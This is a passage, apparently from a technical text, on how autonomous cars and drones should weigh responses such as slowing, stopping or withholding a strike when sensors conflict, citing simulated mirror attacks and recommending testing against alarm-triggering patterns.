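A check that detects a conflict still has to lead to some action. Let $p$ be the chance that the object is real, $L$ the harm of ignoring a real one and $C$ the cost of responding to nothing. Responding is worthwhile, assuming it prevents the harm, if

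$$pL > (1-p)C.$$

When only the camera reports a pedestrian in the earlier example, $p$ is 1.8%. A response is then justified if the harm it could prevent is more than about 54 times the harm or disruption it could cause. Easing off the accelerator almost certainly meets that test, but an emergency stop in front of a lorry may not.

| Response | What it gains if the doubt is justified | What it costs if the alarm is false |
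|---|---|---|
| Slow down | From 40 km/h instead of 50, the car stops in 10 metres instead of 16 | 3.6 seconds over 200 metres, and some risk from behind |
| Stop | Avoids the collision if there is room | A possible rear-end crash |
| Warn the driver | The driver may notice what the system missed | Drivers learn to ignore the warning |
| Hand over control | A person decides | A sudden demand on someone who may not be watching |
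| Withhold a strike | Civilians may survive an error | A military target may escape or attack |

Even a very short stop can cause a rear-end collision. In the mirror attacks simulated by Bouferroum and colleagues, the car stood still for a median of only 0.88 seconds, but the attacks led to rear-end collisions when another car followed. Slowing early and gently is usually the better first response, because it allows more time for new sensor readings to resolve the conflict and for the following driver to react.

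Handing control to the driver is also less reliable in glare, because the low sun that blinds the camera may dazzle the driver too. The system should slow down while it waits for the driver and be able to stop safely if nobody takes over. A driverless car can only stop safely, unless a remote operator can help, and that operator would be looking through the same cameras.

A drone can wait longer than a car. It can circle, approach from another angle or ask an operator to look again, though this drains the battery and exposes it to enemy fire. Withholding the strike if the evidence still conflicts protects civilians, but it also means the enemy can protect a truck as well with a pattern that reliably raises doubt as with one that hides it. Someone with a mirror could similarly keep cars slowing down at a junction all day. Teams should therefore test with patterns computed to trigger the alarm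 as well as to evade it, and record how long the car or drone takes to return to normal.
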